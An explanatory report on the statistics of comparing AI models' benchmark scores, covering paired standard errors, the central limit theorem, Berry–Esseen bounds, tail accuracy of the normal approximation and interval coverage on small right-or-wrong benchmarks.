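# When benchmark score differences between models can be treated as normally distributed, and what goes wrong in the tails when they cannot

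## What does it mean to call a score difference roughly normal?

A benchmark is a set of scored tasks, or items, for testing AI models, such as exam questions, programming problems or jobs for a software agent. A model's headline score is usually its average over all the items, and people usually claim that model A beats model B because A has the higher average. How strongly the gap supports that claim depends on how much it would have changed with a different but equally good set of items. The usual way to estimate that change is to treat the gap as one draw from a normal distribution, the symmetric bell-shaped curve that a mean and a standard deviation describe completely.

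*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports that only 16 per cent of more than 400 benchmark papers contain any statistics. According to *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), evaluations that do report error bars or significance tests typically rely on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent quantities tend towards a normal distribution. To interpret most error bars, readers therefore need to know exactly what that normal distribution describes.

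### Redrawing the benchmark

Suppose model A answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and model B answers 60. These scores could have been different, because the benchmark could have contained another 100 questions of the same kind. The models could also have given other answers to the same questions, since a language model picks its words partly at random.

Current practice for handling both sources of luck goes back largely to Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Miller's starting point is to imagine that the items came at random from an infinite, unseen population of possible questions. What an evaluator wants to know is a model's average over that population, and the benchmark gives an estimate of it. Miller then splits the score on item $i$ into two parts, $s_i = x_i + \varepsilon_i$. Here $x_i$ is the average the model would reach on that item over endless attempts, and $\varepsilon_i$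 is the luck of the one attempt it made. Redrawing the benchmark changes the $x_i$, rerunning the model changes the $\varepsilon_i$, and the two variances add up:

$$\mathrm{Var}(s) = \mathrm{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2],$$

where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of $\varepsilon_i$ on item $i$.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls the two terms data noise and prediction noise. Data noise is easy to overlook because rerunning the models on the same questions doesn't expose it. In Wang's example, two models answer 100 true-or-false questions, and one gets 50 right while the other gets 52. Both give the same answers every time, so there is no prediction noise. But across fresh draws of 100 questions, the number the first model gets right has a standard deviation of 5, so a two-question lead is very weak evidence that the second model is better.

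Prediction noise, unlike data noise, shrinks when the evaluator averages several attempts by each model at each item. Miller works out a case in which item difficulty is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The data variance is then 1/12 and the prediction variance 1/6, so two attempts per item remove a third of the total variance, four remove half, and no number of attempts removes more than two thirds. Wang measured both components for more than 100,000 pairs of models on right-or-wrong benchmarks and found that prediction noise is typically the larger one in paired comparisons, which makes averaging worthwhile. But averaging does not add items. If each of 100 questions is attempted ten times, there are still only 100 observations, and an analyst who counts them as 1,000 will get a standard error that is too small.

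Some claims about models don't require the imagined population. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary from the US standards agency, separates benchmark accuracy, meaning performance on the questions in the set, from generalised accuracy, meaning performance across all similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. Someone who cares only about a published list of driving-test questions (Wang's example) can ignore data noise. Most claims about models are broader than that, so from here on a score difference means an estimate of the difference in the population. This definition is limited because question writers don't draw their questions at random from any population, and the formulas below can't be used to check whether the imagined population resembles the tasks people care about.

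### The formulas

Since both models face the same items, the natural unit of analysis is the paired difference, A's score minus B's score on the same item: $d_i = s_{A,i} - s_{B,i}$. Its average $\bar d$ over the $n$ items equals the gap between the two headline scores. If someone redrew and reran the benchmark many times and wrote down $\bar d$ each time, the resulting spread of values would be its sampling distribution. The standard deviation of that distribution is the standard error. Nobody actually repeats the benchmark, so Miller estimates the standard error from the one set of differences at hand:

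$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i}(d_i-\bar d)^2}.$$

An analyst who has only the two published averages with their separate standard errors has to fall back on the unpaired version, $\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2+\mathrm{SE}_B^2}$. The variances behind the two are

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(s_A)+\mathrm{Var}(s_B)}{n}\ \text{(unpaired)},\qquad \frac{\mathrm{Var}(s_A)+\mathrm{Var}(s_B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(s_A,s_B)}{n}\ \text{(paired)}.$$

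The covariance is usually positive, because models tend to find the same items hard. Subtracting it removes the luck that both models share, such as an unusually easy draw of questions. If both models' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance. Wang gives the example of HumanEval, a programming benchmark with 164 items. At around 50 per cent accuracy, an unpaired comparison needs a gap of about 11 points to reach the usual threshold of significance, and a paired one needs about 8. If the paired comparison also averages over repeated attempts, 2 to 4 points are enough.

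For a single model on right-or-wrong items, the standard error simplifies to $\sqrt{\bar s(1-\bar s)/n}$. With partial credit, this formula makes the error bars too wide, because scores between 0 and 1 with a given average vary the most when every score is either 0 or 1. Miller found that the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models used the formula for fractional scores.

Dividing the average difference by its standard error gives the z-score, $z=\bar d/\mathrm{SE}$. Statisticians also call it the studentised statistic or t-statistic when, as here, the standard error comes from the same data. When we use the normal approximation, we treat this ratio as a standard normal variable (mean 0, standard deviation 1) if the two models are equally good in the population. The p-value, significance threshold and confidence interval all follow from this approximation. The p-value is the probability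 that two equally good models would produce a z-score at least as far from zero as the observed one. A standard normal variable is more than 1.96 from zero 5 per cent of the time, so by convention a difference is significant when $|z|>1.96$. The 95 per cent confidence interval, $\bar d \pm 1.96\,\mathrm{SE}$, excludes zero in exactly those cases.

A 5 per cent test and a 95 per cent interval are named for the rates they are designed to have. A test's nominal level is the false positive rate it is meant to have, and its Type I error rate is how often it actually reports a difference when there is none. An interval's coverage is the share of repeated samples in which it contains the true value, which may not be the 95 per cent on its label. If the sampling distribution has the shape that the normal approximation assumes, and the standard error is accurate, the actual rates match the intended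 ones. Otherwise they differ, and the printed output does not show it.

Miller also uses the normal curve to calculate how many items an evaluator needs to detect a true gap of 3 points 80 per cent of the time. With a paired variance of 1/9 per item, the number is $(1.96+0.84)^2\times(1/9)/0.03^2$, or about 969. All of these formulas assume that the items are independent. For items that come in related groups, such as several questions about one passage, Miller uses clustered versions of the formulas.

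### A comparison by hand

To work through the 70-to-60 result, we need to know which questions each model got right, and we can't get that from the two averages alone. Suppose the 100 items split as follows.

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 52 | 18 | 70 |
| A wrong | 8 | 22 | 30 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The models agree on 74 of the 100 items, so the paired difference on each of those is 0. The other 26 are discordant items, meaning one model is right and the other wrong. The difference is +1 on 18 of them and −1 on 8, so the average difference is (18 − 8)/100 = 0.10.

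The squared differences sum to 26. Subtracting $n\bar d^2 = 100\times0.01 = 1$ leaves a sum of squared deviations of 25. The estimated variance is 25/99 = 0.2525, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.2525/100}$ = 0.0503, and $z$ = 0.10/0.0503 = 1.99. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.2 to 19.8 points. The p-value is 0.047, just below the usual 0.05 threshold, so A's lead is statistically significant by that convention.

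Without the table, an analyst would have had to use the unpaired formula. The separate variances are 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, which add up to 0.45 and give a standard error of 0.067, a z-score of 1.49 and a p-value of 0.14. The difference is no longer significant, even though the models' answers are the same, because the unpaired formula omits the covariance. Both models are right on 52 per cent of the items. If their results were independent, they would both be right on 0.7 × 0.6 = 42 per cent, so the covariance is 0.10. Subtracting twice the covariance from 0.45 gives the paired variance of 0.25.

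The 74 items on which the models agree contribute nothing to the gap, and Wang derives a shortcut that drops them, $z \approx (W_A-W_B)/\sqrt{W_A+W_B}$, where $W_A$ and $W_B$ count the items that only A or only B gets right. Here the shortcut gives $10/\sqrt{26}$ = 1.96, slightly less than 1.99, because it computes the variance as if the models were equally good.

In this example we can check the normal approximation against an exact calculation. If neither model is better, each discordant item is equally likely to go either way, so A's wins are distributed like heads in 26 tosses of a fair coin. The chance of a split at least as lopsided as 18 to 8, in either direction, is 7.6 per cent. So among comparisons with exactly 26 discordant items and two equally good models, a test that rejects beyond 1.96 has a Type I error rate of 7.6 per cent instead of the nominal 5 per cent. With 27 discordant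 items the rate is 5.2 per cent. It changes this much because wins come in whole numbers, so the exact probability of crossing the threshold moves in jumps. The difference is only "roughly" normal because the approximation replaces these discrete outcomes with a smooth curve, and how much that matters depends on where the threshold falls.

### Three distributions that are easy to confuse

AI benchmark scores are not normally distributed, and people often say this makes such tests unsuitable for the benchmarks. Whether the lack of normality is a problem depends on which distribution they mean.

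"Roughly normal" could describe the distribution of scores on individual items. Right-or-wrong scores take two values and their paired differences take three, so neither can look like a bell curve. Skewness and excess kurtosis describe how they depart from normal. Skewness measures asymmetry. It is the average cubed deviation from the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation, and is zero for any symmetric distribution. Excess kurtosis measures how heavy the tails are relative to a normal distribution. It is the average fourth power of the deviation, divided by the fourth power of the standard deviation, minus 3, which is the normal distribution's value. Kurtosis is not strictly a measure of how peaked a distribution is, according to *The Statistical Meaning of Kurtosis and Its New Application*, though textbooks often present it as one. A model that is right half the time has item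 scores with skewness 0 and excess kurtosis −2, the lowest possible value. The paired differences in the table above have skewness 0.19 and excess kurtosis 0.76.

None of this disqualifies the z-score, because it uses the items only through their average. In *The Importance of the Normality Assumption in Large Public Health Data Sets*, Lumley, Diehr and colleagues (2002) reject the widespread belief that the t-test is valid only for normally distributed outcomes. They argue that in large samples it is valid for any distribution, and support this with simulations on extremely non-normal data. Arawjo recommends non-parametric methods (methods that assume no particular shape) because model outputs "are rarely normal", which is correct but concerns item scores. That reason carries weight in Arawjo's own setting, evaluations with fewer than 100 items, where the average is less likely to be close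 to normal, but it is a poor reason to distrust the z-score on a benchmark of 5,000 items.

The average scores of many models on one benchmark form a different distribution. Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, examined such distributions while looking for a small set of benchmarks that predicts a model's results on all the others. The data included the accuracies of 5,452 language models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Smola ran a Shapiro–Wilk test on each subject. The test's statistic, W, is close to 1 when a sample fits a normal distribution well. After correction for multiple tests, normality was rejected for all 57 subjects, with a median W of 0.84. It was also rejected for all 56 tasks of a text-embedding benchmark and for 60 of 114 benchmarks pooled from several leaderboards. The pooled count is lower partly because some samples were smaller,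 which makes departures from normality harder to detect.

Smola's 57 rejections of normality out of 57 don't show that normal error bars on MMLU scores are wrong, because Smola's samples consist of models. The scores in them vary because some models are stronger than others, and the shape of that variation depends on which models people submitted. A leaderboard with one group of entries near the guessing rate and another near the top would have two humps however many questions the benchmark contained. A paired test fixes two models and estimates how their gap would vary with other items, without using the scores of the remaining 5,450. The rejections don't invalidate Smola's own analysis either, but for a different reason. Its predictions use only means and correlations, and the formula behind them is the best linear predictor whether or not the scores are normal.

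Some claims do depend on scores being normally distributed across models. Suppose someone argues that a model scores three standard deviations above the leaderboard average, so only about one model in 740 would be this good. That argument assumes the scores of the population of models follow a bell curve, and Smola's tests count directly against it.

The test needs the sampling distribution of the average difference, or more exactly of that difference divided by its estimated standard error, to be near normal. This distribution can be close to normal even when the item scores are far from it. *Resampling-based methods for biologists* shows this with counts of polar bears, which are whole numbers with a long right tail. Averages of 10 counts are still visibly skewed, while averages of 75 follow a normal curve well. In the worked example, each paired difference is −1, 0 or +1, yet the average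 of 100 of them can take 201 values and clusters around its centre.

Miller relies on this when he argues that the central limit theorem applies to any evaluation with a large number of questions and scores of finite variance. On that view, resampling methods such as the bootstrap are unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the estimator is complicated. Any score between 0 and 1 has finite variance, but an unbounded score, such as money earned in a simulated business, may not. Researchers disagree about how many questions are enough. Wang accepts more than 100, while Bowyer and colleagues accept the theorem for benchmarks with thousands of questions and reject it below a few hundred. They disagree about how quickly the averages approach a normal distribution as the number of questions grows, and testing individual question scores or leaderboard averages for normality can't resolve that.

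### Tail-based conclusions

A sampling distribution can match the bell curve well near its centre but badly in the tails, so it also matters which part of the curve a conclusion relies on. A tail-based conclusion depends on the probability of a rare outcome. Every significance test uses the tails to some extent (a 5 per cent test uses the outer 5 per cent of the curve), so the term is best kept for claims that depend on much rarer outcomes.

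The same data can support both a verdict of significance and an exact p-value. In Miller's illustration, two invented models differ by 2.5 points on a mathematics benchmark of 5,000 questions, with a paired standard error of 0.7, which gives a z-score of 3.6. The difference is significant at the 5 per cent level as long as the true cut-off is below 3.6, even if it is well above the normal curve's 1.96. To report p = 0.0004, however, an analyst needs the normal curve to be accurate 3.6 standard errors from the centre. Wang goes further into the tail when he describes a z-score beyond 5, which has a probability of less than one in a million under the normal curve, as "beyond doubt".

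Leaderboards produce claims that depend on the far tail of the normal curve, even when nobody quotes a tiny p-value. Twenty models make 190 pairs. An analyst who wants at most a 5 per cent chance of any false positive among them can use the simplest correction for multiple comparisons, which divides 0.05 by 190. Each pair must then reach p < 0.00026, a z-score beyond 3.65. Picking the best of many models also depends on the tail, because luck is likely to have pushed the top score among many noisy ones unusually high.

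## Why does averaging over many items make the difference nearly normal?

An average over 100 items is extreme only if chance pushes most of the scores in the same direction, whereas a huge number of combinations of high and low scores produce an average near the middle. The sampling distribution is therefore concentrated in the middle. By the central limit theorem, it is also close to a normal curve, almost regardless of how the item scores are distributed.

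Draper and Guo (2021), in *The Practical Scope of the Central Limit Theorem*, state the theorem for identical items. Suppose the paired differences $d_1,\dots,d_n$ are independent and share one distribution, with mean $\delta$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ that is neither zero nor infinite. Then as $n$ grows, the distribution of

$$Z_n=\frac{\bar d-\delta}{\sigma/\sqrt n}$$

approaches the standard normal. For every cut-off $z$, the probability that $Z_n\le z$ approaches $\Phi(z)$, the probability that a standard normal variable is at most $z$, and the largest gap between the two over all cut-offs also shrinks to zero. The theorem puts no other condition on the shape of the distribution, and it gives no value of $n$ that is large enough.

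The $d_i$ can be identically distributed even if some items are harder than others. If the items are drawn at random from a population, as Miller assumes, every draw has the same chance of being a hard item, and difficulty is one more source of randomness in $d_i$.

Laplace's argument of 1810, the first for a general class of distributions, shows where the curve comes from. Laplace used what statisticians now call the characteristic function, the average of $e^{itX}$ for a random quantity $X$. Its logarithm for a sum of independent quantities is the sum of their separate logarithms. If a single difference has skewness $\lambda$ and excess kurtosis $\eta$, carrying Laplace's expansion two terms further gives, for $Z_n$,

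$$\log\psi(t)=-\frac{t^2}{2}+\frac{\lambda\,(it)^3}{6\sqrt n}+\frac{\eta\,t^4}{24\,n}+\dots$$

The first term alone gives the standard normal distribution. Only the later terms depend on the items, and they shrink as $n$ grows. The average of $n$ items has skewness $\lambda/\sqrt n$ and excess kurtosis $\eta/n$, so using 100 times as many items divides the skewness by 10 and the excess kurtosis by 100.

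### Items of unequal difficulty

The version of the central limit theorem that assumes identically distributed items doesn't fit every benchmark. Rerunning two models on a fixed list of questions gives score differences that are independent but have different distributions, because some questions are harder than others. The same happens when a suite takes a set number of items from each of several subjects. Bowyer and colleagues argue that the size of a large suite such as BIG-Bench doesn't justify applying the theorem to it, because data from two sub-tasks can't be identically distributed. They say analysts should treat each sub-task separately.

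The objection holds against the version for identical items, but the Finnish mathematician Jarl Waldemar Lindeberg proved one that needs only independence and a condition on the variances. Let item $i$ have mean difference $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$, and let $s_n^2$ be the sum of the variances. The standardised total is approximately normal for large $n$ if, for every $\varepsilon>0$,

$$\frac{1}{s_n^2}\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}\!\left[(d_i-\mu_i)^2\,\mathbf 1\{|d_i-\mu_i|>\varepsilon s_n\}\right]\to 0.$$

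The indicator selects deviations large enough for one item to shift the total by a noticeable fraction of the total's standard deviation. The share of the variance that comes from such deviations must vanish, so no single item may dominate. A benchmark with 1,000 one-point questions and a final project worth 1,000 points has the kind of dominant item this condition rules out. The gap between two models would depend almost entirely on which of them passed the project. Its distribution would have separate humps, and adding questions would not merge them if the project's weight grew in proportion.

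A suite of ordinary questions from many sub-tasks has no such item, so its pooled average can be close to normal. What unequal difficulty does change is the variance. Tang and Tang (2019), in *The Poisson binomial distribution*, review the case of independent right-or-wrong items with success probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$ that average $\bar p$. The number of successes has variance

$$n\bar p(1-\bar p)-\sum_i(p_i-\bar p)^2.$$

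If a model has a 90 per cent chance of answering each of 50 questions correctly and a 10 per cent chance on each of another 50, its average is 50 per cent, and the binomial formula $n\bar p(1-\bar p)$ gives a variance of 25 for the number of correct answers. If the questions stay fixed and only the model's answers vary, the variance is 25 − 16 = 9, so the standard deviation is 3 questions instead of 5. Wang calls the 16 data noise, and it must be included when the claim is about a population of questions.

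### What bounded scores guarantee

When every score lies between 0 and 1, every paired difference lies between −1 and 1, so all its moments are finite. Lindeberg's condition is also easy to meet. No difference can deviate from its mean by more than 2, so the sum in the condition is exactly zero once $\varepsilon s_n$ exceeds 2. This happens for every $\varepsilon > 0$ if the total variance $s_n^2$ grows without bound as the benchmark gets longer.

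But boundedness doesn't determine how quickly the average becomes normal. Skewness and kurtosis have no upper limit even when the scores are bounded, because their formulas divide by powers of the standard deviation, which can be tiny.

A model with a 0.2 per cent chance of solving each of 1,000 very hard tasks is expected to solve two. Tang and Tang explain that when successes are this rare, the count follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events, much better than a normal one. The chance of six or more successes is about 1.6 per cent, but the normal curve gives 0.7 per cent, even with a half-step adjustment for whole-number counts. The general bound that Tang and Tang cite for the error of the normal approximation is $0.7915/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ here is the standard deviation of the count. The bound is 0.56 in this example, and the number of tasks affects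 it only through $\sigma$.

With partial credit, even two equally good models can have skewed differences. Suppose A scores 0.9 higher than B on one item in ten and 0.1 lower on the rest. The average difference is 0.1 × 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0, but the skewness is 2.7.

### The moments of a right-or-wrong difference

For right-or-wrong items, the mean difference $\delta$ and the discordance rate $d$ (written without a subscript) determine every moment of the paired difference. The discordance rate is the probability that exactly one of the two models answers an item correctly. The paired difference is +1 with probability $(d+\delta)/2$, −1 with probability $(d-\delta)/2$, and 0 otherwise.

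The derivation is short because $d_i$ only takes the values −1, 0 and 1. Its odd powers all equal $d_i$ and average $\delta$, while its even powers all equal $|d_i|$ and average $d$. The variance is therefore $d-\delta^2$. The third central moment is

$$\mathbb{E}[d_i^3]-3\delta\,\mathbb{E}[d_i^2]+2\delta^3=\delta-3\delta d+2\delta^3,$$

and dividing by the cube of the standard deviation gives

$$\text{skewness}=\frac{\delta\,(1-3d+2\delta^2)}{(d-\delta^2)^{1.5}}.$$

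In the 70-to-60 comparison, $d=0.26$ and $\delta=0.10$, which gives 0.1 × 0.24/0.125 = 0.19, as before.

If there is no true difference between the models, $\delta=0$. Every win on a right-or-wrong item counts the same, so the models must win equally often and the skewness is zero. The variance and the fourth central moment both equal $d$, so the excess kurtosis is $d/d^2-3=1/d-3$. This is −1 when the models disagree on half the items and 47 when they disagree on 2 per cent.

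Low discordance rates are common when the models are closely related. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) applies the same three-valued calculation to models before and after compression, which agree on the large majority of items. The excess kurtosis of 47 is large, but averaging over $n$ items divides it by $n$, leaving $1/(nd)-3/n$, where $nd$ is the expected number of discordant items.

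A real difference between the models can bring back skewness. If A beats B on 2 per cent of items and never loses to it, then $d=\delta=0.02$ and the skewness of the difference on a single item is 6.9. This skewness affects confidence intervals around a real gap, but not the false positive rate, which is defined for the case where there is no gap.

### A bound on the error

The Berry–Esseen theorem supplies what the central limit theorem lacks, a limit on the error at a given number of items. For independent, identically distributed differences,

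$$\max_z\left|P(Z_n\le z)-\Phi(z)\right|\le\frac{C\rho}{\sqrt n},\qquad \rho=\frac{\mathbb{E}|d_i-\delta|^3}{\sigma^3}.$$

Esseen's original constant $C$ in 1942 was 7.5. The best value proved for every $n$ is 0.4690, which Irina Shevtsova reached in 2013, according to the history of improvements in *The Berry–Esseen constant*. The constant can't be lower than 0.4097, because Esseen found a two-valued distribution that needs one that large. *The Berry-Esseen Constant Conjecture is Eventually True* (He and Cheng, 2026) proves that 0.4097 is enough once $n$ passes a threshold of about $2e^{10^{17}}$, which is more items than any benchmark will ever have. Whether 0.4097 works for every $n$ is still open, but a proof would matter little for model comparisons because it would lower the bound by only 13 per cent.

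With right-or-wrong items and no true difference, the third absolute moment is $d$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt d$. So $\rho=d/d^{1.5}=1/\sqrt d$, and the bound becomes

$$\frac{0.469}{\sqrt{nd}}.$$

The number of questions enters only through the expected number of discordant items. These three benchmarks have very different lengths but the same bound.

| Questions | Discordance rate | Expected discordant items | Excess kurtosis of one difference | Excess kurtosis of the average | Berry–Esseen bound |
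|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2% | 100 | 47 | 0.009 | 0.047 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 7 | 0.007 | 0.047 |
| 200 | 50% | 100 | −1 | −0.005 | 0.047 |

Wang's rule that the theorem applies above 100 questions should therefore be based on the number of discordant items instead. If two models disagree on 5 per cent of questions, a 100-question benchmark has about five discordant items, and the bound is 0.21.

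Even with 100 discordant items, the bound is too loose to guarantee that a 5 per cent test is accurate. The test relies on a probability of 0.025 in each tail, but the bound allows an error of 0.047, so the theorem guarantees only that the true tail probability is between 0 and 0.072. The same error is tolerable for a statement about the centre, such as that A's average comes out below its true value about half the time.

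The bound falls below 0.025, the nominal size of the tail, at 352 expected discordant items. It takes about 35,000 to bring the bound down to a tenth of that size. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) lists the counts for some close pairs on a public leaderboard. On Winogrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a Mistral model and Meta's Llama-3-8B disagreed on 241 items, which split 121 to 120. With 241 expected discordant items, the bound is 0.030, which is still larger than the tail.

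Derumigny, Girard and Guyonvarch (2021), in *Explicit non-asymptotic bounds for the distance to the first-order Edgeworth expansion*, make the same point for general data. They call a bound uninformative when it exceeds the nominal level of a one-sided test. For distributions with kurtosis up to 9 (excess kurtosis up to 6), the Berry–Esseen bound is uninformative up to 593 observations at the 10 per cent level, 2,375 at 5 per cent and 59,389 at 1 per cent. Right-or-wrong differences need somewhat fewer observations because their third moment is known exactly. At a discordance rate of one in nine, which gives a kurtosis of 9, the bound is uninformative at the 5 per cent level only up to 791 questions, or about 88 discordant items.

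### Why the bound is so weak in the tails

The bound is nearly tight at the center of the curve, but this report is concerned with the tails. Draper and Guo tabulate exact probabilities for 100 tosses of a fair coin. A's wins among exactly 100 discordant items follow the same distribution if the models are equally good. An even split has probability 0.080, so the chance of 50 wins or fewer is 0.540, while the normal curve gives 0.500, an error of 0.040. For this symmetric case the constant in the bound can be as low as $1/\sqrt{2\pi}\approx0.399$, a result by Lutz Mattner cited in *On a bound of the absolute constant in the Berry–Esseen inequality* (2018). With that constant, the bound for 100 tosses is also 0.040.

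The normal approximation's error is largest in the middle, where the exact distribution rises in its largest steps, which a smooth curve can't match. These steps get smaller as the spread grows. Baillon, Cominetti and Vaisman (2008), in *A sharp uniform bound for the distribution of sums of Bernoulli trials*, proved that no single value of a sum or difference of independent right-or-wrong scores has probability above $0.4688/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the total.

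Further into the tail, the steps are smaller, and so is the absolute error. A 60-to-40 split has a z-score of 2, for which the normal curve gives a one-tailed probability of 0.023. The exact probability is 0.028. The error of 0.006 is a seventh of the bound but a fifth of the exact probability, and an error that large can change whether a result near the threshold counts as significant. In one comparison on the HellaSwag benchmark in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, the normal approximation gives p = 0.049, while an exact test on the discordant items gives p = 0.054.

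Extra assumptions can improve the guarantee, though not by much for right-or-wrong scores. If the distribution has no skewness, Derumigny and colleagues lower their 1 per cent figure from 59,389 to 17,934. If it is also smooth enough, the figure falls to 1,062. Right-or-wrong differences can't meet the smoothness condition because they take only evenly spaced values.

Draper and Guo regard absolute error as the right standard for most applied work. They argue that getting extreme tails right in relative terms takes enormous samples and has little relevance day to day. One of their goals is to get a central probability of 0.999 right to within 0.0005. That is excellent accuracy for the centre, but an error of 0.0005 is half of the 0.001 left in the tails. Their standard is therefore too lenient for very small p-values, which are tail probabilities. Draper and Guo also mention that George Pólya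 named the theorem "central" for its importance, while many French probabilists take the word to mean the centre of the distribution as opposed to its tails. The French reading is more useful for benchmark comparisons.

### Estimating the variance

The results so far divide the average difference by its true standard error, whereas a studentised statistic uses an estimate. Bowyer and colleagues cite the usual justification, Slutsky's theorem, by which the ratio still has a normal limit if the estimated variance converges to the true one. This result also applies only in the limit and doesn't give the sample size needed for the normal approximation to be accurate.

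If the differences were themselves normal, the ratio would follow Student's t-distribution, and treating it as normal would introduce only a tiny error. *On the Berry–Esseen bound for the Student statistic* (Pinelis, 2011) cites a maximum gap of 0.158/(n − 1) between the two distributions, or 0.0016 for 100 items. For other distributions, the error still shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ if the third absolute moment is finite. Bentkus and Götze proved this, as *Berry-Esseen bounds for self-normalized martingales* (2017) recounts. The explicit bounds on the error are much weaker. With 400 right-or-wrong questions, a discordance rate of 25 per cent and no true difference, the best of Pinelis's bounds is 0.38, about eight times the bound for a known variance. An earlier bound with a constant of 25 gives 2.5, which is uninformative because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

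Most of this penalty disappears when items are scored right or wrong. Pinelis uses the sum of the differences divided by the square root of the sum of their squares, and the t-statistic is an increasing function of that ratio. Each squared difference is 1 on a discordant item and 0 elsewhere, so the ratio is $(W_A-W_B)/\sqrt{W_A+W_B}$, the same as Wang's shortcut, and estimating the variance only requires counting the discordant items. If the models are equally good and the items are independent draws from the population, the coin-toss bound applies, and the error is at most 0.399 divided by the square root of the number of discordant items.

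Partial-credit scores have no such protection. In the earlier example, A gains 0.9 on one item in ten and loses 0.1 on the others, so the models are equally good. With 30 items, there is a 4 per cent chance that A has no big wins. Every difference is then −0.1, the estimated standard error is zero and the z-score is infinite. There is a 14 per cent chance that A has exactly one big win, which gives a z-score of −2.0. The big wins supply all of A's gains and most of the variance, so a benchmark with few or none of them makes A look worse and the standard error look smaller. A test that rejects beyond 1.96 would therefore declare B the better model at least 18 per cent of the time. With the true standard error, the z-score could never fall below −1.83, so the test would never wrongly favour B.

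## How many right-or-wrong questions are enough?

Much of the trouble on small right-or-wrong benchmarks also comes from a standard error that shrinks because the data happen to lack variety. Such benchmarks are becoming more common, because specialised questions with reliable answers are expensive to write. Bowyer and colleagues' examples include AIME, a mathematics competition with 15 problems; MLE-bench, with 75 machine-learning contests; and LiveBench, which averages 55 questions per task. They reject the normal approximation below a few hundred questions, a range that includes all three. HumanEval, with 164 questions, is also in that range, but Miller uses normal error bars for it in his illustrations.

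### Coverage in simulated benchmarks

Bowyer and colleagues tested the error bars on simulated benchmarks, where they knew every model's true accuracy. They drew 100 accuracies uniformly between 0 and 1, and for each one generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes, N = 3, 10, 30 and 100. They calculated intervals by several methods, at 100 nominal confidence levels from 80 to 99.5 per cent, and counted how often each interval contained the true accuracy. They repeated the experiment with five random seeds, and the standard error of the measured coverage was at most about 0.1 percentage points.

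At N = 100, the nominal 95 per cent interval from the normal approximation covered the true accuracy 92.5 per cent of the time, so it missed 7.5 per cent of the time instead of 5. Coverage was even lower at smaller sizes. The Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval stayed close to 95 per cent coverage at all four sizes.

A second experiment compared two models whose answers were independent, as when an analyst has only two published averages or the models faced different questions. The normal interval for the difference again had coverage far below its nominal level when N was small. Replacing the normal curve with Student's t-distribution improved coverage, but at small N the intervals were more than 100 points wide. Bowyer and colleagues also used Fisher's exact test to construct an interval for the odds ratio (one model's odds of success divided by the other's). That interval is guaranteed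 to reach its nominal coverage, but it was infinitely wide in 43.5 per cent of datasets at N = 3 and 1.9 per cent at N = 100.

In the third experiment both models answered the same questions. Each question received a pair of correlated normal variables, and a model got the question right if its variable was positive. The correlations averaged one third, to imitate the way models tend to find the same questions hard. The paired normal interval fell well short of nominal coverage at small N, and only the Bayesian methods came close. (A further experiment covered questions that come in related groups.)

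### Why the interval vanishes

The standard error of a single model's accuracy is $\sqrt{\bar s(1-\bar s)/n}$, which is zero when the model gets everything right or everything wrong. The 95 per cent interval after 20 correct out of 20 therefore runs from 100 per cent to 100 per cent, as if the model could never make a mistake. Bowyer and colleagues found such intervals in real results from a 20-question tool-use benchmark and from the 15-question AIME 2025 II. Scores near 0 or 100 per cent cause a milder problem, in which the interval includes impossible values. With 17, 18 or 19 correct out of 20, for example, the upper limit is above 100 per cent.

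These zero-width intervals account for about 1.9 of the 2.5 points by which average coverage at N = 100, 92.5 per cent, falls short of 95 per cent. If accuracies are spread evenly between 0 and 1, every number of correct answers from 0 to N is equally likely, so a perfect or zero score has probability 2/(N + 1). That is 50 per cent at N = 3, 18 per cent at N = 10, 6.5 per cent at N = 30 and 2 per cent at N = 100. A zero-width interval always misses the true accuracy, so average coverage can't exceed 50, 82, 94 and 98 per cent at these four sizes.

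How badly the normal interval fails therefore depends on how many models score close to 0 or 100 per cent. Arawjo ran similar simulations with 12 fixed pass rates between 2 and 98 per cent, seven of them within 10 points of 0 or 100. The normal interval covered the true rate 69.1 per cent of the time with 15 questions and 91.3 per cent with 100. Arawjo also drew small samples from real benchmark results and treated the full benchmark's average as the truth. Coverage was then 84.9 per cent with 15 questions and 94.9 per cent with 100. So 100 questions may be enough to use the normal interval for a typical model on a typical benchmark, but not for a model that gets nearly everything right.

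### Intervals that don't collapse

The Wilson interval keeps the normal curve but changes the standard error. Instead of using the observed score, it calculates for each candidate accuracy $\theta$ the standard error that $\theta$ would imply, and it keeps every $\theta$ for which

$$|\bar s-\theta|\le z\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)/n},\qquad z=1.96.$$

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in $\theta$, and its two solutions are the limits:

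$$\frac{1}{1+z^2/n}\left[\bar s+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\bar s(1-\bar s)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}\right].$$

If the model with 20 correct answers out of 20 had a true accuracy of 90 per cent, the standard error would be 6.7 points and its perfect score would be 1.5 standard errors above that accuracy, so 90 per cent is inside the interval. If its true accuracy were 80 per cent, the perfect score would be 2.2 standard errors above it, so 80 per cent is outside.

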